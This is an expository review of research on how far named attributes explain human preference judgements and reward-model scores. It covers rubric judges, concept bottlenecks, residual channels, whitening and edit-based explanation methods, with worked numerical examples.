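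For upvotes on stories, the search so far had raised AUC by 0.015, and 36.7% of the proposals in the last round were new, so further searching should add at most about 0.009. This estimate assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen.

To find irrelevant clues, they tested whether each feature still predicted success after they scrambled the words, or when they compared only texts of similar length, topic or date. A language model then judged whether the feature measured the quality of the work or its circumstances. They rejected clues such as newswire boilerplate in press releases and an answer's position on a web page. Depending on the clue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the models' scores.

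### Shares in seven tasks

Here the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. These are the results for some of the tasks:

| Decision | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share for programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of machine-learning papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
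| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Accepted programming answers | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Public comments that an agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |

The high figure for jokes surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to articulate. But one of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability". A language model that scores a joke for virality is more or less predicting its upvotes from what it learned about popular jokes in training. A criterion can therefore have a name and still rely on judgement that nobody has spelled out. "Misdirection", another strong criterion, comes closer to an explanation.

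Expert selections, such as prizes and magazine picks, had the smallest gaps, and community votes had the largest. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with collective tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for norms that a group shares but can't fully state. Pooling people with different tastes could produce the same pattern, because it can create residuals that no individual has. The researchers acknowledge that they don't separate shared unstated preferences from differences between raters, because they have data on individual raters only for peer review.

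They did test another version of this explanation, in which each subfield has its own criteria. Fitting separate models to subfields barely changed the gap, which for story upvotes was 0.126 with separate models and 0.124 with a single one. This test doesn't rule out disagreement among readers of the same kind of story.

The gaps affect which text a model ranks first. In 16 tasks, the texts came in natural groups, such as answers to one question. In 13 of these tasks, the full model's top pick in each group matched people's choice more often than the criteria model's did. When the models picked different stories, people's favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. For paper citations, the ratio was 4.4.

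### Two averages that look alike

In thirteen tasks that allow the comparison, the researchers' own programs and criteria captured an average of 62% of the full model's gain over chance. That is close to the 67% for chat data, but the two studies count different things as named attributes. Movva and colleagues count a feature's numerical value, including any part its description doesn't cover. Spangher and colleagues count only the score a language model gives after reading the written criterion, which is a stricter test of what words can convey.

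This difference seems to matter. HypotheSAEs, one of the four discovery methods, is earlier work by Movva and others that also describes the features of a sparse autoencoder. When Spangher and colleagues had a language model score texts on 20 of these descriptions, the AUC for story upvotes was about 0.60, compared with 0.689 for the criteria from ExperiGen, the strongest rival method. This result isn't a direct test of the newer method, which analyses differences between paired responses and learns from much more data.

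In the chat data, a rater compares responses to the same prompt and picks one, whereas citations and upvotes also depend on attention, timing and what other people have already endorsed. The unexplained part of a paper's citation count is therefore only indirect evidence about the residual in a chatbot reward model. The comparisons within groups of answers are somewhat more direct evidence.

### Longer lists and smaller gaps

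Both studies searched for attributes until the returns seemed to diminish. Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128, which produced 72 distinct named features in Community Alignment instead of 24 but didn't improve their predictions.

Two methods of searching for attributes can each find some that the other misses. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put ten of these principles and ten features from their own method into one regression. Across the five regressions, 34 of the 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles were statistically significant.

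The effect was larger for creative work. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from other discovery methods to their own, along with their estimate for criteria still undiscovered, the average unexplained share across the thirteen tasks fell from 38% to 21%. The gap shrank from 0.127 to 0.080 for story upvotes and nearly disappeared for changes to government rules after public comment.

The researchers' estimate of what remains undiscovered also looks less reliable than it first appears. They tested it by treating earlier searches as if they had stopped partway through, then checking whether later rounds gained more than the formula allowed. A footnote reports that the limit held at all 30 stopping points, but the appendix shows it holding at only 18, with most of the failures early in a search. In eight of thirteen tasks, the criteria found by a single outside method performed better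 than the researchers' own list would even with its estimated further gain. A search that keeps producing the same ideas will look complete even if a different search would find more.

Human experts might find even more, since no expert in any of the seven fields wrote criteria for the study. But the researchers ruled out several easier ways to close the gap. Better wording for the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUC, a hypothetical ideal judge would add at most 0.031, and more flexible ways of combining the scores made no difference. In the story task, the part of the full model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap, so the full model had evidently learned something missing from the criteria.

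### A reward model is not a ceiling

The gap also depends on how good the unrestricted model is. In a task based on the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual selection of very short fiction, programs and criteria had an AUC of 0.605, while the unrestricted model had 0.593. The unrestricted model had access to everything the criteria described, so it must have been limited by how well it could learn, probably because the task has only 1,568 stories. A residual may well exist in these data even though the comparison shows no gap.

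Movva and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted choices in Community Alignment with 68.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. This suggests that model size wasn't limiting accuracy on this dataset, though both models belong to the same family and learned from the same comparisons. More data or a different kind of model might still improve accuracy.

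Having more than one rater judge each pair would give an independent estimate of the highest AUC a model could reach. If every pair has a 1-point gap, so that each rater prefers the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, two raters will agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. A developer who measured that agreement could work out that the maximum AUC is 0.73 without training a model. Real pairs have gaps of different sizes, so the calculation would need several raters per pair, but most preference datasets have only one.

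The full model's AUC can also overstate how well it captures taste, because the model may have learned clues unrelated to taste. Spangher and colleagues subtracted the part of the full model's score that their list of irrelevant clues could predict. For story upvotes, the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 for programs and criteria. For jokes, it fell from 0.747 to 0.641, below the result for their criteria. The full model kept its lead in only three of thirteen tasks.

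The researchers regard the other ten results as uninformative because this subtraction, like style control, also removes real quality that happens to accompany a clue. This is fair, but the gap in those ten tasks could then come from either the clues or the quality that accompanies them. The list of clues also involves value judgements. For stories, it includes short, fragmented paragraphs, which some readers might enjoy, and the researchers acknowledge that no statistical test can settle whether such a feature is part of quality.

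### Predicting a choice without causing it

A named attribute can predict choices well without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, probably because raters were rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism. Of the raters, 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got a lecture on renting clothes or buying second-hand. Raters might have rejected a lecture on thrift just as readily.

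The share-of-signal calculation counts "mentions sustainability" as a successful named attribute because it predicts people's choices, even though they are probably reacting to irrelevance. The prediction will fail on prompts where sustainability is relevant, such as a request for advice on cutting household emissions. A reward model can learn the same mistaken association, because it can pick up features that predict choices without causing them.

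This problem makes the named share overestimate how much of human preference the named attributes cause, while a short list of attributes or a poor measure of them makes it an underestimate. Neither study can show how much of the named share is causal, because both analyse existing texts. To find out, a researcher would have to change one property of a response, keep the rest the same, and ask people to choose again.

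## Reward models built to isolate or exclude the residual part

An ordinary reward model adds the attribute part and the residual term into one number, so researchers can only estimate their shares afterwards. Developers can instead build the separation into the model. The strictest designs compute the score from named attributes alone, so they have no residual term. Looser designs give the residual a separate channel, train attribute scores alongside an unrestricted preference score, or try to name the features the network uses.

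### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a language model, scores a response. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learn a rubric from human choices without training any network. In place of the Bradley-Terry formula they put

preferred response = J(x, y₁, y₂, R),

where J is the verdict of a language-model judge and R is the rubric. The human comparisons change R and leave the judge as it was.

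For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria that would explain why the winner won, and the judge applies them to the same pair. If the judge picks the loser, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times. A second step removes duplicates by turning each criterion into a vector and repeatedly adding the one that most increases the volume the chosen vectors span. A criterion that restates an earlier one adds almost no volume. On HelpSteer3-Preference, the process stopped after 70 comparisons with about 60 criteria, which it then grouped under five headings.

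With this rubric, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Skywork's ordinary reward model, trained from the same Qwen3 model on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%, though Skywork's Llama-based version reached 86.5%. The Qwen3 judge scored 74.4% with no rubric, 78.9% with a prompt adapted from another benchmark, and 79.7% with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The learned rubric therefore adds 6.5 points over using no rubric, but only about one point over the best simpler alternative.

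The formula has no residual term, but the separation still fails in the judge, which has to determine what "clarity" means, whether a response has it, and how much weight it gets relative to the other criteria. The judge does this using preferences learned in its own training, and the count of 70 comparisons doesn't include that training. The "virality" criterion for jokes had the same weakness.

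The rubric does seem to reduce the preference for length and formatting. Xie and colleagues used the judge to label comparisons and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after an adjustment for style, while the win rate of a model trained on Skywork's labels fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. But the Skywork figures come from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

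### Learned weights for written criteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, give each criterion an explicit weight, which brings the formula closer to the attribute part b·a:

F(x, y₁, y₂) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, y₁, y₂).

Here zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the two responses on criterion i. It starts at 1 if only the first response meets the criterion, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The judge then adds or subtracts 0.25 depending on which response does better on that criterion. The weight wᵢ is the same for every prompt, while αᵢ(x) selects the few criteria that suit the prompt. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with F in place of the score gap, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria together.

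Suppose the first goldfish poem meets "keeps a steady rhyme" and the second does not, so z is 1.25. Both meet "stays on the subject", but the second does so slightly better, so z is −0.25. If the products αᵢ·wᵢ are 0.5 and 0.4, F is 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.525, which gives a 63% chance that raters prefer the first poem. The closing image can't change this figure unless a criterion covers it or it affects the judge's verdict on another criterion.

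The training data were about 36,600 comparisons from HelpSteer3. After fitting the weights, the method collects the comparisons that F gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes plausible but worse responses to the same prompts, and the method then generates new criteria to distinguish the preferred response from these worse ones. Three rounds produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria, and the judge applies six of them to each prompt.

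The main test, RubricBench, contains pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead judges. The second column below averages results across twelve categories from the general tests RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Method | RubricBench (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 61.0 | 90.3 |
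| Judge without a rubric | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| Judge with rubrics it wrote itself | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| Judge with learned rubrics | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Judge with human-written rubrics | 83.1 | – |

The 22-point lead over Skywork holds for pairs on which ordinary judgement tends to fail. On the general benchmarks, the learned rubrics raised the judge's average score by 0.2 points, which left it 3.1 points behind the trained reward model. Individual categories changed much more. The rubrics raised accuracy on precise instruction-following in RewardBench 2 from 67.5% to 81.9%, but lowered accuracy on safety from 91.4% to 82.8% in RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% in RewardBench 2.

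The criteria's numerical weights matter as much as their wording. When Sun and colleagues weighted the six selected criteria equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Scoring each response separately, as a reward model must, lowered accuracy only to 79.7%.

A model with no residual also can't account for a criterion missing from its list. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. One response supplied the polished text, and the other gave four bullet points of advice. The judge chose the advice because the learned criteria covered structure and coherence but not whether the response had done the task. That criterion is easy to name, and an ordinary reward model might have learned it from the comparisons even though no one had listed it. Excluding the residual therefore removes preferences that could have been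 listed but weren't, along with any tacit ones.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept-bottleneck reward model replaces the outside judge with a network that computes the attribute scores itself. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use

r(x, y) = w(x)·c(x, y),

where c is a list of ten attribute scores, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and w(x) is a list of weights computed from the prompt. Accuracy can therefore count for more in a medical answer than in a joke.

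Training gives equal weight to two losses. One is the usual loss for predicting which response won. The other compares the attribute scores with labels recording which response has more of each attribute. GPT-4o supplied these labels for responses in UltraFeedback.

Ten labels per comparison are expensive, so the experiments test which labels to buy first. Choosing the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty improved the attribute scores faster than choosing at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. Laguna and colleagues don't compare the bottleneck with an ordinary reward model, so their results don't show how much accuracy reward models lose when restricted to ten attributes.

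The restriction is also weaker than the formula suggests, because of leakage. An attribute score leaks when it carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose steady rhyme is one of the attributes, with a weight of 2, and the goldfish poems have rhyme scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The gap of 0.2 gives the first poem a lead of 0.4. The choices of raters imply a lead of 1, because they also like something unlisted, such as the closing image. Training can make up the difference by raising the first poem's rhyme score to 1.0:

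2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.

The rhyme label is still satisfied, since the first poem does rhyme better. Both losses fall, but the score named "rhyme" now includes 0.6 points that come from the closing image.

Checking the attribute scores against their labels won't reveal this, because the scores rank the two poems correctly on rhyme. Editing a score might, because resetting the first poem's rhyme score to 0.7 also removes its credit for the closing image, which an edit to rhyme should not affect.

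One remedy is to allow only yes-or-no attribute scores, which have no spare precision to encode anything else. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this kind as its non-leaky baselines. However, a yes-or-no score can't distinguish good rhyme from excellent rhyme. Another remedy is to train the attribute scores on attribute labels first and freeze them before training on the preference data. This stops the preference loss from distorting the scores, but it can't correct labels that are already contaminated. A judge that likes a response overall may mark it as more readable, just as the students who disliked the cold teacher found fault with his accent.

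Laguna and colleagues use "leakage" for a related problem in the underlying language model. Models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during training produced internal vectors in which the ten attributes were strongly correlated, and extra attribute labels did not improve them. The experiments therefore used Llama 2, which predates the dataset. If the attributes are that strongly correlated, a score named "honesty" may mostly measure general approval.

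### A separate channel for the residual

A developer who expects any list of attributes to be incomplete can keep a residual and give it its own place in the model. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, do this for robots. The reward for an action is

r = r⁰ + r′,

where r⁰ is a prior reward that the designer fixes before training and r′ is a learned correction. The prior might be a simple rule, such as a penalty proportional to the distance between the gripper and the object. The correction is a neural network that receives the robot's state, its action and the value of r⁰. It learns from comparisons of short clips of the robot's behaviour, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the total reward r.

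Fixing the prior reward r⁰ removes the ambiguity between attribute weights and residual, because the designer sets the weights and the correction r′ is whatever remains. Cao and colleagues justify this form by treating r⁰ as the mean of a normal distribution over plausible rewards, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of r′ to the training loss. In practice, they rescale r⁰ to a standard deviation of 1 and replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps r′ between −1 and 1, so the correction can be as large as one standard deviation of r⁰.

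In simulated tests with a button and a door lock, robots trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The design also handled wrong labels better than an ordinary learned reward. When 10% of the comparisons in the button task were wrong, robots with a hand-written prior and a correction succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the ordinary learned reward. With 15% wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 2.3%. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a block, the success rates after 800,000 steps of simulated training were 95% and 0%. Most of the preferences came from a program with access to the true reward, but the design also did better in a test with five human volunteers.

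Cao and colleagues then reversed the sign of the prior, so that it rewarded the opposite of the task. Robots could not learn the task from the reversed prior alone, but with the correction they again reached 100%, because r′ had learned to invert it. This means that r⁰ alone doesn't explain the robot's reward. A chatbot's reward could likewise combine a written rule favouring brevity with a residual that favours length more strongly. Putting the residual in its own channel shows how much it adds to each score, but doesn't keep it from overlapping with the named attributes or cancelling them.

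Concept models with a side channel have the same problem. Marcou and colleagues describe an earlier design by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that adds the output of an unrestricted predictor to a concept-based prediction, just as u is added to b·a. The side channel helps when the concepts miss something relevant. But it can also duplicate the concepts, and then correcting a concept by hand changes the prediction less than it should.

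Their own model deals with this by linking the two channels. It treats the concept scores and the residual values as jointly normal, so a correction to a concept also changes what the model expects the residual to be. With one concept and one residual value, the change is

expected shift in residual = (covariance of residual and concept / variance of concept) × correction.

If the concept score and the residual both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. An extra training loss penalises wrong predictions made after all the predicted concepts have been replaced with their true values, which keeps the model responsive to corrections. The mechanism needs some dependence between the two channels, because a correction would not change the residual if they were independent. If they were nearly identical, the residual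 would add almost nothing.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on photographs of birds and other animals, using concept lists they had deliberately made incomplete by cutting one from 112 concepts to 22 and another from 85 to 9. They report that the model predicted better than rival concept models and that corrections still worked. They also cite a distinction between harmful leakage and benign leakage, which carries extra information without making corrections less effective. Benign leakage may be acceptable to a developer who wants to edit a reward model, but an analyst who wants to know how much of the score comes from rhyme would still get a wrong answer.

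A good deal of a model's ability can depend on a residual channel. In one language model, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking how an everyday description continues, from about 0.36 to about 0.31. Guessing among the four options scores 0.25, so the removal eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over chance. HellaSwag doesn't test human preferences, so the figure can't be applied to reward models.

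### Training preference and attribute scores together

The designs so far change how the score is computed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, leave the ordinary preference score w·h in place and train a second set of outputs, A·h, to predict attribute ratings from the same internal vector h. The loss for the two together is

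−log σ(w·h(chosen) − w·h(rejected)) + ‖A·h − ratings‖².

The second term is the squared error of the predicted attribute scores. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different responses. After training, the preference score can be used alone. Nothing restricts which information from the text can affect w·h. The ratings influence w·h only indirectly, by changing the vector used to compute both outputs.

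With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 comparisons, the jointly trained preference score reached 72.8% on RewardBench, against 68.2% for an ordinary reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, the joint model scored 71.0% and the ordinary one 64.2%. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the joint model was also trained on rated responses, 240,000 in the larger run and 20,000 in the smaller. The strongest other baseline, which used no attribute ratings but was also trained to keep generating text, scored 71.5% with 400,000 comparisons and 69.5% with 40,000.

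Joint training also made the attribute scores better at predicting preferences. In the smaller data setting with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their average picked the preferred response on RewardBench 79.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% after training on ratings alone. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparisons with correcting the positions of responses in the shared vector space. But RewardBench measures agreement with preferences, so it can't show whether the coherence score became a better measure of coherence or absorbed general approval from the comparisons, in which case the improvement would be leakage.

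A theorem in the paper connects the two outputs. Under assumptions that include a positive overall correlation between them,

average attribute score ≥ k · preference score − ε,

for some constants k and ε. If k is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a preference score of 6 must have an average attribute score of at least 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees respectable quality on the attributes. The guarantee is only as strong as ε is small, however. The theorem assumes that the internal vectors are bounded, and for bounded vectors a large enough ε satisfies the inequality whatever the two outputs measure. It also concerns the predicted attribute scores, which may leak.

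Joint training gives an analyst the attribute readouts A but not the weights b, so dividing the preference score still requires a convention.

### Reading the score from sparse features

Instead of choosing attributes in advance, a developer can let a sparse autoencoder find features and compute the reward from those. The sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model (SARM), by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, scores a response as

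r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ·zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. All of the reward passes through the features, so the only part without a name is the contribution of features that nobody can describe.

The autoencoder learns its features from a billion tokens of general web text, with no preference data. It takes as input the vector halfway through a Llama model at the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of whole passages instead of individual words. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. The developers then discard the upper half of the Llama model, freeze the autoencoder, and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on about 80,000 comparisons to train the lower half and the weights wᵢ.

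This version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an earlier Skywork model built on the full Llama. Two versions based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5% and 64.2%. The Skywork comparison uses leaderboard results for a separately trained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. A closer control, which replaced the autoencoder's learned features with random ones, scored 68.4%. The learned features therefore help, but reading the score through them could still be less accurate than using an ordinary readout.

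GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after training, from passages that activated each feature. It described feature 58353, which raises the reward, as technical and analytical content, and feature 17289, which lowers it, as harmful actions and advice. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature, which gave them fairly precise control over the reward. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed.

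The descriptions fit the features less well than this suggests. One feature labelled as ethical considerations was active on "feel free to ask", a stock ending for chatbot replies. Another, labelled derogatory and offensive, was active on a mild joke about people from different countries walking into a bar. Movva and colleagues' descriptions for chat data also fitted their features only loosely, and there is no obvious reason to expect SARM's to fit much better.

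An analyst could still split SARM's score by adding up the contributions of features with adequate descriptions and treating the rest as the residual. Features that activate too rarely for anyone to describe would go into the residual. For the others, the split depends on how vague a description the analyst will accept. Leakage also remains possible, because preference training changes the layers that feed the frozen autoencoder. The strength of the "technical content" feature can therefore come to depend on anything that helps predict choices.

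### Whitening a preference score

Whitening works on existing scores, so it does not need a new reward model as the other designs do. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses it to combine rubric scores with an ordinary reward model's score, keeping only the part of that score that the rubric does not predict.

They began with a failure of rubric-only training, in which a policy's win rate on Arena-Hard started to fall while its total rubric score kept rising. They attribute this partly to incomplete rubrics. They sorted chat criteria into five dimensions (instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety), and a single prompt's rubric covered only two to five of them. A general preference score could fill the gaps, but it overlaps with the rubric, so adding the two would reward the covered qualities twice.

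The method first standardises each score among several responses to the same prompt, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then subtracts from the preference score p whatever a linear regression on the rubric scores predicts, and divides the result by its standard deviation. Take a single rubric score a whose correlation with p is 0.8. The regression predicts 0.8a, and the variance left over is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, with a square root of 0.6. The whitened preference score is therefore

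(p − 0.8a) / 0.6.

The table applies this to three responses. The second-to-last column averages the rubric score with the original preference score, and the last column averages it with the whitened preference score.

| Response | Rubric score a | Preference score p | Whitened preference | Plain average | Average after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
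| Second | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The second response has a high preference score, but no higher than its rubric score predicts, so it gets no additional credit. The third is above average on both scores but still has a negative residual. Whitening moves the first response ahead of the second because the first response's preference score is well above what its rubric score predicts.

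Dividing by 0.6 enlarges whatever is left, including noise, so an error of 0.1 in the preference score becomes 0.17. If the correlation were 0.99, the divisor would be 0.14 and the same error would become 0.71. The whitened remainder therefore becomes less reliable as the rubric explains more of the preference score.

Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with several versions of the reward. The preference score came from a Skywork reward model. These are the resulting scores on Arena-Hard, averaged over the last third of training; the untrained policy scored 61.75:

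| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Total rubric score | 67.41 |
| Preference score alone | 77.08 |
| Sum of total rubric score and preference score | 78.12 |
| Five dimensions and preference score, standardised but not whitened | 78.13 |
| Five dimensions and preference score, whitened | 79.58 |

Training on the preference score alone beat training on the rubric by almost ten points, so the rubric left out, or measured badly, a lot of what raises the benchmark score. Adding the rubric to the preference score gained about one more point, and whitening gained another 1.45. These results cover one small policy and one domain, with no error ranges, so the last difference could be chance. A language model judges Arena-Hard, and if it gives high scores to some of the same features as the Skywork model, the benchmark will favour policies trained on the preference score.

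The gain from whitening may not come from separating the two signals either. In the example with one rubric score, the average after whitening works out as

½ · [a + (p − 0.8a)/0.6] ≈ 0.83p − 0.17a.

The rubric score now counts slightly against a response. This happens whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.71, because the subtraction then removes more of the rubric score than the average adds back. With five dimensions, the weights depend on the correlations among all the scores. But whitening always changes the balance between rubric and preference, so a fairer test would compare it with unwhitened sums that give the preference score different weights.

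The order of the scores matters just as much. Whitening leaves the first score as it is and reduces each later one to what the earlier scores don't predict. Xia and colleagues put the preference score last, which credits the rubric with all the variation the two scores share. At a correlation of 0.8, this shared variation is 64% of the preference score's variance. With the preference score first, the rubric would become the residual, (a − 0.8p)/0.6, and the average would be about 0.83a − 0.17p. The second response in the table would then rank first and the first response last, even with the same texts and original scores.

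Putting the preference score last applies the orthogonality convention again, and it likewise tends to overstate the share of the named attributes. The regression captures only linear relationships, so any nonlinear effect of a rubric dimension stays in the residual. The content of the residual also changes from prompt to prompt, because the method uses only the dimensions that each prompt's rubric covers. If a rubric has no criterion for factual reliability, the whitened preference score can include that quality, which Xia and colleagues had already named.

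## Finding out what the residual term contains

Whitening isolates the part of a preference score that a rubric doesn't predict, but it leaves that part without a name. An analyst can look for names by experiment, because a reward model will score any text, including an edited one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract the attribute part from each score and find the pairs of responses, to the same prompt, with the largest remaining gaps.
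2. Describe one difference between the two responses in such a pair.
3. Add the described property to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. Score the edited responses.
5. If both scores move as predicted, add the description to the list of attributes, refit the weights and start again.

Suppose someone asks how to keep sourdough bread from going stale. Two responses both recommend a paper bag, a cool cupboard and freezing the leftovers. The reward model gives one 3.0 and the other 1.0. Length, formatting and accuracy explain 0.5 of the gap, which leaves a residual gap of 1.5. The analyst notices that only the higher-scoring response ends with a warning: "After four days nothing will bring the crust back, so make toast." The analyst proposes "admits what the advice can't fix" as a description of what the residual term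 rewards.

Adding the warning to the lower-scoring response raises its score from 1.0 to 1.8. Deleting it from the higher-scoring response lowers that score from 3.0 to 2.1. The warning is 12 words long, so with a length weight of 0.5 per hundred words, length accounts for 0.06 of each change. That leaves 0.74 and 0.84, each about half of the residual gap. The analyst still has to check the description on other pairs, since it was written to fit this one, and look for what explains the other half of the gap.

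The descriptions can come from a person, a language model, or sparse-autoencoder features like those Movva and colleagues found in preference data and those SARM uses to compute its score.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a small language model to write the descriptions. The model first learns the format from about 4,800 examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several descriptions for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model makes the edits. The researchers match the descriptions that pass both the add test and the remove test with an equal number that did not, and use DPO to train the small model to prefer those that passed.

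Before each edit, a language model checks that the property is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. It also copies out short phrases that show the property. The editor focuses on those phrases, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged, including mistakes.

He and colleagues compared their explainer with GPT-4o and with Contrastive Explanations, an earlier method that uses a fixed list of broad attributes such as clarity and informativeness. Each method supplied three descriptions for each of 300 new pairs. These are the results for a reward model called FsfairX:

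| Source of descriptions | Passed add test (%) | Passed remove test (%) | Passed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attribute list | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| RewardExplainer | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

With the same explainer design, 41% to 43% of descriptions passed both tests on two other reward models, compared with 19% to 23% for the fixed list.

The tests are lenient, because even a small movement in the right direction counts as a pass. The table suggests that RewardExplainer's advantage lies mostly in describing differences that the two responses really have, whereas a word like "clarity" may fit both equally well. Among descriptions that passed the add test, 77% of those from the fixed list also passed the remove test, compared with 74% of RewardExplainer's. In a separate test, a language model saw only a description and the two responses, and had to pick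 the response that fitted better. It picked the higher-scoring one 92% of the time with RewardExplainer's descriptions and 74% of the time with the fixed list.

RewardExplainer explains the whole gap between two scores, including the part due to attributes already on an analyst's list. To study the residual, an analyst would have to give it pairs with large residual gaps and discard any descriptions of listed attributes.

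Descriptions that work for single pairs can also be hard to combine. He and colleagues condensed the descriptions from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One is for plain answers without digressions, and another is for answers that add background beyond the question. Both may be right for different prompts, but the list doesn't specify which, so it can't be used to predict the score of a new response that digresses.

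### Edits that change several things

Two language models graded RewardExplainer's edits on how well each changed only the target property, and the average grades were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. However, one published example shows how hard it is to change a single property. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the target property was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response claimed that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, but also that they can't naturally fly. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0.

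That edit made the response both more direct and more accurate. In the remove test, the editor moved the denial to a later sentence of the other response, which stayed correct, and the score fell by only 1.3 points. Some of the 2.7-point rise may therefore be a reward for accuracy, which is on nearly every analyst's list.

Editors also leave traces of their own style. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting each response twice. In the sourdough example, the editor would delete the warning, which lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.1, and then put a warning back. If the restored version scores 2.7, the warning adds 0.6, and the other 0.3 of the drop came from the editor's style. The versions scoring 2.1 and 2.7 have both been through the editor, so the effects of its style largely cancel. This method does not remove the effects of changes that come with the property itself. For example, an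 editor can hardly make an evasive answer direct without also making its claim clearer.

The effects of separate edits also don't sum to the score gap between two responses. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a worked solution that ends in v = 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6, and two other removals lowered it by 0.5 and 1.0. These drops total 5.1, about twice the 2.4-point gap that the three descriptions were supposed to explain. An analyst therefore can't use each edit's effect as a weight in b·a, and has to refit all the weights together.

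### Training on edits that should and shouldn't matter

Edits can also change what a reward model learns. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a training method called Crome, which assumes that every attribute of a response is either causal or spurious. Causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, determine the response's true quality, while spurious ones, such as length, only correlate with it in the data. The method also assumes that a language model can list the causal attributes. It doesn't need a list of the spurious ones, which could be very long.

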